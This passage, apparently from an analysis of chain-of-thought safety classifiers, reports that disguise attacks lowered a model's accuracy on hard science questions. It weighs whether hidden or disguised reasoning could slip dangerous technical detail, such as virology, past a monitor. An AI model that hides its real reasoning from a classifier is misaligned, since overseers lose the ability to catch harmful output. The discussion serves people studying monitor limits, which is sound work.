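Hiding the reasoning also makes a model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks that disguise both the question and the answer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. A model that must reason in disguise about an unfamiliar subject would probably lose at least as much accuracy. But the large difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy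 less.

The argument is strongest for tasks that combine many sources. It is much weaker for the virus paper, because the generator can copy a table of mutations into a summary with hardly any reasoning. The argument also assumes that the classifier can read the chain of thought and that the generator writes its real reasoning there. A longer text only helps if the classifier understands it, so when the dangerous step is a technical detail, the classifier still needs enough virology to notice it.
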